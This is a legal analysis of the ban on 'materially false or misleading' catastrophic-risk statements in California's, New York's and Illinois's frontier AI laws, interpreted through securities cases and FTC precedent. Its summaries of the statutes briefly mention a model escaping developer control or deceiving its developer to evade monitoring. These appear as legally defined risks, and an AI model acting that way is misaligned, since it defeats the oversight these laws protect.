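# When a False or Misleading AI Safety Statement Is Material Under State Frontier AI Laws

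## The three state laws and the words they use

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems. The laws largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they require disclosure. A developer must publish how it manages the risk of a catastrophe and report serious incidents to the state. It may not make any "materially false or misleading" statement about that risk or how it manages it.

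The safety documents for a new model can be very long, and some sentence in them will be wrong. Whether a wrong sentence breaks the law depends on the word "materially." In ordinary legal usage, a fact is material when it is important enough to a particular reader, or to a particular decision, that an error about it has legal consequences. The three legislatures did not specify who that reader is or how important the fact must be, and no known court decision has settled either question.

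Only California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), is in force today. It took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act) take effect on January 1, 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws under the headings of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The ban on false statements applies to all three areas, since each depends on the developer giving an honest account.

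### Who the laws cover

Under all three laws, a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer, and most of the duties apply to these larger companies. Businesses that license someone else's model, or build products on top of it, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

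The definition of catastrophic risk further limits which statements the laws cover. There must be a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity by the federal government.

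So a statement can be badly wrong about something serious and still fall outside these laws. If a company misled parents about how its chatbot talks to teenagers, the frontier laws would not cover it, though other statutes might well apply.

### What developers publish and what they file in confidence

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write a standing safety framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. Several concern the models: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow from an assessment, the review of assessments and mitigations before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the role of outside evaluators. Others concern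 the organisation, such as its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its response to incidents, its internal governance, the outside standards it draws on and its rules for updating the framework. The tenth is risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

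A transparency report, by contrast, covers a single release. Every frontier developer must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and may include it in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a launch. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model.

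The false-statement rule matters mainly for those additions, such as the summaries of risk assessments, because they address catastrophic risk. A wrong release date or an inflated list of languages is not a statement about catastrophic risk, so nobody needs to ask whether the error is material.

Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set or agree to another schedule. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. Developers also report critical safety incidents to these bodies. Examples include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased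 catastrophic risk. All three states exempt both kinds of report from their public-records laws, so government officials may be the only outside readers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Recipient of confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
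| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Enforcement and penalties

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. *California § 22757.15* (2025) bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and caps it at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois also base the penalty on severity, but they raise the cap for repeat violations. The Illinois figures appear in the Senate-passed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figures for the final law.

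These penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and the leading laboratories are far above that threshold. At the signing ceremony, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The total penalty may depend heavily on how courts count violations. The California penalty section does not settle whether a transparency report with five misleading sentences is one violation or five.

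The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk binds every frontier developer, but the penalty sections apply only to large ones. A start-up with an enormous training run and $200 million in revenue could violate the ban and owe no penalty under those sections. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits under their acts. Both preserve duties and remedies under other law, however, so the same statement might still expose a company to a claim under a different statute.

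DWT's lawyers regard the New York and California laws as likely targets of a presidential executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. California may also tighten its law. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's office proposed mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout development and deployment, broader incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap the use of AI to build its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are recommendations, so section 22757.12 and its penalties are unchanged. If the Legislature adopted baseline standards, a company's claim to have met them would probably be easier to check than a claim to have followed a framework it wrote itself.

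### Two prohibitions

Section 22757.12(e) of the California code contains two bans on "materially false or misleading" statements. The broader ban applies to every frontier developer and covers statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about its management of that risk. The narrower ban applies to large frontier developers and covers statements about their "implementation of, or compliance with" their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

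The two bans cover different kinds of error. If a developer publishes an inaccurate result from a bioweapons test, the broader ban applies whether or not the developer has a framework, because the result is a statement about catastrophic risk. If a large developer announces that it completed every review its framework requires when it skipped one, the narrower ban applies directly, and the state does not have to show that the skipped review would have uncovered any danger. The state must still show that the misstatement was material, but it is less clear here what the misstatement must be material to. It could be the level of risk or the public's ability to tell whether a company keeps its commitments.

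New York and Illinois copied this language almost word for word, including California's operative phrases and exception. The bans are in section 1421(4) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and section 10(f) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The surrounding duties differ. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A New York framework should therefore contain more specific sentences, which are easier to prove false.

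Illinois's bans start in January 2027, a year before its duty to have a framework. Even during that year, the text of the narrower ban seems to cover a large developer's statement that misdescribes its compliance with the framework it has under California's law. Illinois defines a framework simply as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, and any large developer that complies with California's law already has one.

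Neither ban is limited to the documents that the laws require. The texts refer to "a" statement and set no condition on where the developer makes it. On a plain reading, the bans cover a blog post, an executive's interview or a summary sent in confidence to a state agency, as long as the statement is on a covered subject. This makes it harder to judge whether a statement is material, since a state emergency official and a casual reader of a company blog will care about different things.

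None of the three legislatures appears to have defined "material". The word is not among New York's sixteen numbered definitions or the definitions at the head of the Illinois Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), goes through that bill's main definitions without giving one for "material". New York could still define the term by regulation. According to DWT, the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed", and no California agency has a comparable general power. A New York regulation on materiality would not bind a California judge, but lawyers would surely cite it because the statutory wording is identical.

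### How the phrase took shape

California settled its wording early. The earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the July 16 hearing, shows that the bill already barred large developers from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. That version had no good-faith exception and no separate ban on misdescribing compliance with a framework, and it left the penalty amount blank.

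By early September, legislators had narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, according to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and moved internal-use assessments from public disclosure to confidential filing. They had also exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

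The words "materially false or misleading" did not change through all this, which is modest evidence about what they mean. If "materially" already excused honest mistakes, the exception would have added little. The more natural inference is that materiality excludes errors that do not matter, whatever the developer's state of mind, while the exception protects some errors that do matter, because the developer made them honestly and reasonably.

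New York arrived at the same phrase less directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. That version, the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, forbade a large developer to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents the section required. An earlier New York State Senate draft used the same wording and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

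Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, 2026. The original had an effective date of March 19, so it may technically have been law for about a week. The current code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists January 1, 2027 as the effective date of the whole article.

The rewrite removed "knowingly" from the ban, so the Attorney General no longer has to prove that the developer knew its statement was false, although good faith matters under the exception. It also removed "omissions" and extended the ban to statements made anywhere, where the original covered only those in or about required documents. The original put "materially" after "false", so any knowing falsehood in a safety document broke the law, however trivial, while a misleading statement had to be materially misleading. The new text puts "materially" before "false".

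Courts often treat a deliberate change of wording as a change of meaning, but that inference is weaker for the loss of "omissions", because New York's legislators replaced the whole article rather than editing the old sentence. They modelled the new article on California's to bring the two states into line. They may have dropped "omissions" because they decided not to penalise silence, or the word may have disappeared only because they copied California's statute. The moved adverb is better evidence of a change in meaning, because a trivial falsehood is plainly treated differently under the two versions, whatever anyone intended.

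### Degree or importance

"Materially false" could mean false to a large degree, as when people call two figures "materially different", or it could mean false about something important.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to hold back any model that scores above 50 percent on a test of bioweapons knowledge. Its transparency report gives a model's score as 49 percent, but the real score was 51. The error is only two points, yet it matters a great deal because the company's own rule required it to hold the model back. Now suppose the same report names the wrong database as the place where staff kept the results. That statement is completely false, but correcting it would not change anyone's view of the risk.

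The degree reading gets both cases backwards, which is a good reason to doubt it. It also works poorly for statements that are either true or false, with no degrees in between, such as "An outside evaluator tested the final model." The importance reading works for these statements too. A court that adopted it would still consider the size of a numerical error as evidence of whether the error mattered, since a larger error is usually more likely to matter to somebody.

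The degree reading has some support, because "materially" often refers to an amount elsewhere in the same laws. A lawyer defending a developer could fairly ask why the word's meaning should change from one subsection to the next.

"Materially" probably modifies "misleading" as well as "false," because readers normally apply an adverb to both adjectives when it precedes two parallel adjectives that share a noun. Grammatically, it could modify "false" alone, but a developer would then be liable for any misleading statement, however trivial, and for false statements only when they mattered. It would be strange to enact a law that allowed an outright falsehood about which database held the results but prohibited a literally true sentence that left the same wrong impression. New York's original text also shows how a drafter can attach the adverb to only one adjective, by placing it directly before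 that adjective.

The adverb "materially" before "misleading" excludes statements that mislead people only about unimportant things. A system card might, for example, give a reader the wrong idea of which team ran a test. The adverb would be redundant if people were only ever misled about points they cared about, but they often form false beliefs about unimportant things.

### Misleading without being false

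The US Supreme Court distinguished "false" from "misleading" in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had taken three loans totalling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. When the company servicing the debt contacted him, he disputed the balance and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000, which was the amount of the first loan. He did not mention the other two. A jury convicted him under a federal statute that makes it a crime to knowingly make a "false statement" to influence certain financial bodies.

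The justices unanimously held that the statute does not cover statements that are misleading but true. They sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether Thompson's words, in context, had been false.

A developer could easily be in Thompson's position. Its report might state that an outside organisation tested the model before release, when the testers had two days with an earlier version. The statement is true, but most readers will form a false belief about the testing. Under a law against false statements alone, the developer could argue that its statement was literally true. The three legislatures removed that defence by adding "or misleading". *Thompson* does not bind a state court reading SB 53, because it concerned a federal criminal statute with different wording. But it clearly explains the ordinary meanings of "false" and "misleading", and under those meanings "or misleading"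 covers statements that "false" does not.

A ban on misleading statements covers a half-truth more easily than complete silence on a subject, because a half-truth misleads through something the developer said. The original RAISE Act expressly named omissions. So did a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, which used the same "materially false or misleading" phrase for certifications by developers and also made it a violation "to omit a material fact". The enacted Illinois ban has no separate clause on omissions.

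In practice, a regulator must prove that the statement gave readers a wrong account of the facts, either by its words or by the impression it left, and that the difference between that account and the truth mattered.

### "Material" elsewhere in the same laws

Under a common rule of interpretation, a word keeps one meaning throughout a statute. The rule is of limited help here because the drafters used "material" in at least two ways.

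In the definitions, "material" refers to size. A catastrophic risk must be a "material risk", which seems to mean one large enough to take seriously, and a model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which concerns its share in causing it. The definition of a critical safety incident likewise refers to materially increased risk. These uses have nothing to do with a reader, because a model's contribution to a disaster is the same whether or not anyone has been told about it.

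These uses can mislead if someone carries them over into the bans. The bans cover the management of catastrophic risk as well as the risk itself, and for large developers they separately cover compliance with the framework. This weighs against an argument a developer might make, that a false statement is material only when the underlying risk is a "material risk". A company that makes up a safety test has misdescribed how it manages risk, even if the test would have found nothing alarming.

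"Material" means something closer to "worth disclosing" where the laws deal with documents. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish and justify the change within 30 days. In New York and Illinois, large developers must refile their ownership and contact details after a "material change" to them. Both requirements are meant to keep someone outside the company correctly informed, as is the false-statement rule.

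The rule on modifications comes closest. Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testing before every major release, and the developer decides to stop. Rewriting the framework to say so would very likely be a material modification, and the public would be entitled to know. It would be odd if the developer could instead leave the framework unchanged, stop the testing, keep claiming to comply, and then argue that the false claim was immaterial. The comparison does not settle every case, because the modification rule might also cover a rewrite of half the framework that improves clarity and changes nothing of substance. Still, if a developer would have had to announce a change, there is a strong argument that a false statement concealing it is material.

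Illinois auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section and must also describe any "material deviations" from it. A developer could substantially comply and still have a material deviation, because "substantially" refers to the overall extent of compliance and "material" to particular failures that readers of the report ought to know about. The laws also use "substantially" for extent when they require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. The drafters were not consistent enough for this to be decisive, as "materially contribute" shows, but in the provisions about informing people, "material" is better read as "important".

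### The same phrase in a lending law

California had already used these words in *Financial Code section 22161* (2017), which forbids certain lenders and loan brokers from making a "materially false or misleading statement or representation" to a borrower about the terms of that borrower's loan. The section has a parallel ban on such statements to property owners about "assessment contracts", a form of home-improvement financing that the owner repays through property taxes.

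The advertising rule in the same section does not use the word "materially". It bars a lender from advertising anything "false, misleading, or deceptive" and from leaving out material information needed to keep an advertisement from being so. Another paragraph forbids a person to "knowingly misrepresent" material aspects of a transaction. California's legislators thus had models for banning any false statement, for expressly covering omissions, and for requiring knowledge, but they used none of these in SB 53. That fits the reading that "materially" meaningfully narrows the ban and that the developer's state of mind matters only under the good-faith exception.

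The phrase is much easier to apply in the lending law than in SB 53 because the lending law specifies the listener as well as the subject. The listener is a borrower deciding whether to take a particular loan, so a court can ask whether the misstated term would have mattered to that decision. An error in the interest rate would matter in a way that a typo in the lender's fax number would not. SB 53 and its counterparts specify the subject, catastrophic risk and its management, but no listener or decision, so a court applying them will have to find both somewhere else.

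## The securities test: the reasonable investor and the total mix

American securities law has the most developed test for whether a false or misleading statement is material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and courts judge its importance against the "total mix" of information that investors had. Judges applying SB 53 or its counterparts don't have to use this test, since those laws are about catastrophes and securities law is about investments. But lawyers on both sides will probably start from it, because it is fifty years old and New York's courts already use it when the state's Attorney General accuses a company of misleading investors.

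### How a court applies the test

Suppose a mining company tells its shareholders that its largest mine passed a safety inspection in March. A court first has to decide what that statement would have meant to an investor. "Passed" might mean that the inspector found nothing wrong, or only that he or she let the mine stay open.

The court then establishes what happened. Suppose the inspector let the mine stay open but ordered repairs to its ventilation. If investors would have understood "passed" to mean a clean result, what they believed differs from what happened, and the rest of the test is about that difference. The court must decide whether these particular repairs were important, even if everyone agrees that mine safety is important in general.

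A reasonable investor would probably not care about the repairs if they cost $40,000 and the company earns $2 billion a year, but would care if they will close the mine for eight months. Finally, the court looks at what else investors could have known. If the annual report had already described the closure and its cost, the truth about the inspection would have added little to the total mix, and the misleading sentence may well be immaterial.

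The Supreme Court offered the total mix as another way of asking whether the fact was important. But it helps to ask the two questions separately, because even a very important fact may already be well known.

### TSC Industries v. Northway

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute about a takeover. In February 1969, National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries' voting shares from its founder and his family. The founder and his son left the board, and five National nominees joined it. National's president became chairman of TSC's board, and its executive vice president became chairman of TSC's executive committee. That October the board, with National's nominees abstaining, approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National. TSC's shareholders would receive National preferred stock and warrants, which are rights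 to buy a company's stock at a set price. The two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document that asks for their votes, and the shareholders approved the sale.

Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued under a federal rule against proxy statements that mislead about material facts. Northway complained of four omissions. The proxy statement did not mention the posts that two National executives held at TSC, or the official filings in which both companies said that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent. It left out a letter in which the investment bank that had endorsed the deal valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, when their market price was $5.25. It also did not mention that National and a mutual fund with ties to it had been buying National's stock, which Northway thought might be a sign that they were propping up the price.

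The federal appeals court held that the omissions were material without a trial. It defined material facts as all those a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 and replaced "might" with "would".

Almost any fact might matter to a reasonable person. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, agreed with an earlier judge that "might" was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". He warned that so low a threshold could expose companies to heavy liability for insignificant errors, and that managers who feared that liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information" and so make it harder for shareholders to decide. The same could easily happen with system cards, which are already long. A developer that feared a penalty for every missing detail would publish more details, making a failed test harder for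 readers to find.

The Court also declined to require proof that the shareholder would have voted the other way, a standard another appeals court had approved. Marshall's "would" is stricter than "might", but a claimant must show only that the fact "would have assumed actual significance" in the shareholder's deliberations, even if the vote came out the same. He also said that courts should resolve doubts in favor of the shareholders, because management controls what goes into a proxy statement.

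### The total mix at work

Marshall considered each omission separately. The proxy statement prominently reported National's 34 percent stake in TSC, its five nominees on TSC's board of ten, and the jobs that the two executives held at National. Adding the executives' titles at TSC would have told shareholders only a little more about National's influence, so the Court could not call that omission material without a trial. Marshall wrote in a footnote that if the proxy statement had left out the 34 percent stake and the five nominees, the omission would have been so plainly material that no trial was necessary. Those facts would have changed the total mix much more than the titles.

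The argument about the warrants concerned how to calculate a premium. The proxy statement said TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market value of their shares. The size of that premium depended on the value of a warrant and the date of the share prices used.

| Share prices used | Value of a warrant | Premium on TSC preferred stock | Premium on TSC common stock |
|---|---|---|---|
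| November 7, from the proxy statement | $5.25 | 27% | 22% |
| November 7, as the appeals court recalculated | $3.50 | 12% | 2% |
| Early October, as the companies argued | $3.50 | 19% | 14% |

The companies said that early October was the right date, because TSC's shares had since risen on news of the deal. Marshall accepted that they might be right. Shareholders could still have calculated a premium of 27 percent when 19 percent was nearer the truth. The eight-point difference was not obviously important or obviously trivial, and Marshall left it to a trial to decide whether shareholders had made that mistake and whether the difference was material.

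The claim about the undisclosed stock purchases failed for a different reason. The appeals court had wanted shareholders to see the evidence and decide for themselves whether anyone had manipulated the price. The Supreme Court held that without manipulation, the purchases had no bearing on the price and omitting them was not misleading. Northway therefore had to prove manipulation, though it could use circumstantial evidence.

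By analogy, a state that accuses an AI developer of hiding signs of a rigged safety test might have to prove that someone rigged it. The analogy fails where the signs matter in themselves. Nobody suggested that the stock purchases would matter if they were innocent, but an unexplained warning sign in a dangerous model matters before anyone knows its cause.

### Basic v. Levinson and the refusal of bright lines

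*TSC* was about a vote, but in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the same standard for securities fraud, where the usual decision is whether to buy or sell. Basic had been in contact with Combustion Engineering about a merger since September 1976. In 1977 and 1978 it made three public statements denying that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares for less in the meantime sued.

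Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal. Some lower courts had adopted this test. Its supporters said that news of tentative talks could mislead investors, that early disclosure could spoil a deal, and that companies needed a rule they could follow.

The Court rejected these arguments. It answered the claim about misleading investors by quoting another judge, who said the claim "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that a merger may fall through. A need for secrecy may be a reason to say nothing, but it does not affect whether investors would find the talks important. A rule that makes a single event decisive will always cover too much or too little, even if it is convenient for managers. Courts must consider all the facts, and for uncertain events they weigh the probability of the event against its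 magnitude. In 2011 the Court also rejected statistical significance as a bright-line test, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*.

An AI developer may have excellent security reasons for not publishing how its model performed on a bioweapons test, but those reasons do not make a false account of the results any less material.

The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected a rule that would have helped the shareholders. The appeals court had reasoned that even insignificant talks became material once Basic denied them, because they made the denial untrue. Under that rule, every false statement would be material, and the materiality requirement would be redundant. The justices held that falsity is not enough "if the misrepresented fact is otherwise insignificant". If courts read the AI laws the same way, an Attorney General cannot argue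 that a sentence in a transparency report is material simply because it is false.

### An imaginary investor and a real trial

Courts call the test objective because the reasonable investor is hypothetical. A fact may be immaterial even if a shareholder sincerely testifies that it would have worried her greatly. A company also can't defeat materiality by showing that it sincerely believed nobody would care. Testimony from real investors is still some evidence of how a reasonable investor would react.

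The test does not require proof that anyone changed a decision, partly because, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *TSC*, nobody can say with certainty how a vote would have gone if the proxy statement had been accurate. The rule also has a preventive purpose, which is to make managers give shareholders what they need for an informed choice. Managers can defeat that purpose even when the shareholders would have chosen the same way.

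A statement can be material even if nobody relied on it, meaning that nobody acted because of it. Private plaintiffs in a securities fraud case must show reliance because it connects the company's falsehood to their loss. *Basic* made this easier by letting courts presume that people who trade at the market price rely on public statements reflected in that price, unless the company can show otherwise. The false-statement bans in the three AI laws do not mention reliance, and a state seeking a penalty is not trying to recover any one person's loss.

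Materiality is therefore hard to settle early in a case. The parties may agree on every fact and still disagree about what a reasonable shareholder would infer and how much the inference would matter. Marshall called these "delicate assessments" and left them to the trier of fact, meaning the jury or, in a trial without one, the judge. A court can rule for the claimant without a trial only if reasonable minds could not differ on materiality. A developer's lawyers will often be unable to say with confidence, before a statement is published, whether it would be found material.

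### People v. Exxon Mobil

*People v Exxon Mobil Corp* resembles a suit under the AI laws more than *TSC* or *Basic* does. New York's Attorney General, whose office will also enforce the RAISE Act, accused Exxon Mobil of misdescribing how it managed the risks of climate regulation. Justice Barry Ostrager (2019) heard eighteen witnesses over twelve days and dismissed the case. He decided the facts as well as the law, in what Exxon's lawyers at Paul, Weiss (2020) called a "two-week bench trial".

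The state relied on the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud statute, and on a second law against repeated or persistent fraud. Neither law required it to prove intent or reliance. The state had also brought two common fraud claims, including one that investors had relied on Exxon's calculations, but dropped both during closing statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York’s Climate-Change Accounting Case*. The court still had to decide whether Exxon had made a misleading statement and whether it was material, which is much like the question under the AI laws.

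The dispute was about two sets of numbers. Exxon used a "proxy cost of carbon" to estimate how all the world's future climate policies would reduce demand for oil and gas. In developed countries, this figure approached $60 per ton of emissions in 2030 and $80 in 2040. Separately, Exxon estimated the greenhouse gas costs, such as a carbon tax, that it might have to pay on individual projects. The default figures were generally lower, and planners could replace them with local information. In Alberta, for example, the law taxed only a percentage of emissions.

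In March 2014, Exxon published two reports on climate risk in exchange for investors' agreement to withdraw two shareholder proposals. In one of the reports, Exxon described the proxy cost and then said that its businesses had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when they asked for capital. The state said that this and other statements led the public to believe that Exxon applied the published proxy cost to each project's expenses, when its planners often used a lower figure.

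Ostrager found that the reports were not misleading, because they presented the two costs as different. He conceded only that Exxon could perhaps have put the "where appropriate" sentence in bold type. He also found, after reviewing the state's evidence in detail, that any misstatement was immaterial.

The state had said it would call investors who had been misled, but it called none. Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital, whose shareholder proposal had led to one of the reports, did not invest in Exxon or recommend it. She said she was interested in its "big-picture approach". Michael Garland, an official who handled corporate governance for New York City's comptroller, had not read the reports when they came out and made no investment decisions. Roger Read, an analyst at Wells Fargo, read them about a year late and did not recall learning anything new. He rated the stock "outperform" throughout.

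Read's evidence was better for the state than the ruling suggests. He had written in a research report that Exxon placed a proxy cost of carbon "on all its future developments" and was ahead of other companies on climate risk, which looks much like the misunderstanding the state alleged. He also said in a deposition that it was important for him to know whether a company included climate regulation in the expenses of future projects. The New York Attorney General's office (2020) later filed extracts of that deposition with a federal appeals court. Ostrager thought any mistake Read made should not have affected his overall analysis of the stock. That may be true, but under *TSC* a fact can have actual significance for an investor without changing their overall view of the stock.

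The state also offered evidence from Exxon's share price. In a market that absorbs news quickly, a false reassurance should push the price up, or keep it from falling, and the truth should bring it down. An "event study" is a statistical test of whether the price moved more than expected on the day news came out. The state's expert, Eli Bartov, looked for falls on three dates after the reports came out: when a newspaper reported that California was investigating Exxon, when news broke of a federal investigation, and when New York's Attorney General filed court papers against the company in June 2017. He did not check whether the shares rose when the reports themselves came out, and Exxon's expert found that they had not.

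Only the report about California came before a fall in Exxon's share price that was statistically significant by the usual standard, and even that was weak evidence. Exxon's expert said the article was about climate science and did not correct anything Exxon had said about its two carbon costs. Shares may also fall on news of an investigation because investigations are expensive and unpleasant, whatever the outcome. Two months earlier, a front-page report that New York was investigating Exxon had produced no significant fall.

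A second expert, Peter Boukouzis, put the higher proxy costs into 27 of Exxon's internal project models. The projects looked less profitable, but their rate of return still averaged 12.7 percent. At least 19 of the models were not used to make investment decisions, and Boukouzis admitted that he did not understand some of them. He could not identify anything that Exxon would have told investors differently. Finally, the state argued that Exxon should have written down the value of a Gulf of Mexico facility in 2015. Ostrager replied that even on the state's figures the loss was less than one percent of Exxon's market value, though federal securities regulators warn in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 against relying on a percentage alone.

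Two of the judge's broader reasons could help an AI developer. He held that no reasonable investor would make decisions based on speculative costs twenty or thirty years away for unidentified projects. He also said that because Exxon's internal models were secret, any deviations inside them "could not have altered the total mix" available to the public.

The argument from secrecy is poor because the total-mix question is what difference the truth would have made if investors had known it. Their not knowing it cannot settle that question. Taken literally, the argument would make every lie about a confidential practice immaterial, including a lie about a laboratory's unpublished safety tests. A more modest version works better. Exxon had told readers it did not publish the economic basis of its investments, so they had little reason to read exact project figures into a general description.

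The New York Attorney General's office made a different objection, arguing that Ostrager had treated buying and selling as the only investment decisions that mattered, although shareholders also vote and press companies to change. Garland's team did both for the city's five pension funds. But the office chose not to appeal, so no higher court considered the point. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and a better-prepared case might have gone differently. Still, after three and a half years of investigation and pre-trial discovery on a subject everyone agreed was important, the state could not produce one investor who claimed to have been misled.

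### What the test takes for granted

The securities test works as well as it does because investors make identifiable decisions. TSC's shareholders were voting on a single sale, so the court could assess how important each omitted fact was to that vote. Even so, the parties in the Exxon case disagreed about whether voting and lobbying counted alongside buying and selling. Someone who reads a safety framework on a developer's website may have no decision to make.

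Nearly all investors want their shares to be worth more, though they differ in patience and appetite for risk. A court can therefore compare a carbon tax, a lawsuit and a failed merger by asking how each would affect the company's value. Read testified that cash flow was the most important concern for any investor.

Catastrophic risk is harder to convert into money this way. Shareholders can ordinarily lose no more than they invested, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. An investor with purely financial aims might be pleased to learn that a company had cut a safety test short, if doing so let the company release a model ahead of a competitor.

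Finally, investors have a market price, which gives a court some evidence besides the testimony of experts and interested parties. This evidence is imperfect even in securities cases. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) points out that share prices reflect only information the market already has, so they cannot reveal what a company is still hiding. Prices can also move because traders do not believe what they hear. In his partial dissent in *Basic*, Justice Byron White noted that the company's stock kept reaching record highs while it denied the merger talks.

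An event study cannot measure the market's reaction to a privately held developer's statements, because the developer has no public share price. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025. Even a publicly traded developer's share price may have little to do with public safety. If the developer admitted that it had misreported a test and its share price did not move, the error might have been trivial, or it might have endangered people who were not shareholders.

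## Which reader takes the investor's place

If investors are poor judges of catastrophic risk, a court applying SB 53 will have to decide whose judgment to use instead. Candidates from other areas of law are the customer choosing a product, the official making a decision, and the expert staff of a safety regulator. The purpose of the AI laws suggests a fourth, an informed member of the public. These readers care about different things, so the court's choice may determine whether an error is material.

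Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that it tested the released model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In fact, it tested a version from three weeks earlier, which scored 31 percent. It then trained the model further, partly on scientific problems, and released it without repeating the test. When a journalist found out months later, the developer ran the test on the released model, which scored 34 percent. The developer's framework requires it to hold back any model that scores above 50 percent. So the statement was false, but the released model was within the developer's own limit.

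### The customer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a misrepresentation is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The agency often doesn't have to prove this. It presumes that express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to advertise something its customers don't care about. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. For other claims, it may need evidence of materiality, such as a consumer survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature.

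The developer's sentence about the biological-weapons test is an express claim about safety, so under the FTC's approach the state would begin with a presumption that it is material. The reason for that presumption fits less well here, because an advertiser chooses what to advertise, while a large developer has to summarize its risk assessments whether or not any customer wants to read them. The presumption makes more sense for a claim the company volunteered, such as a boast about testing in a launch announcement.

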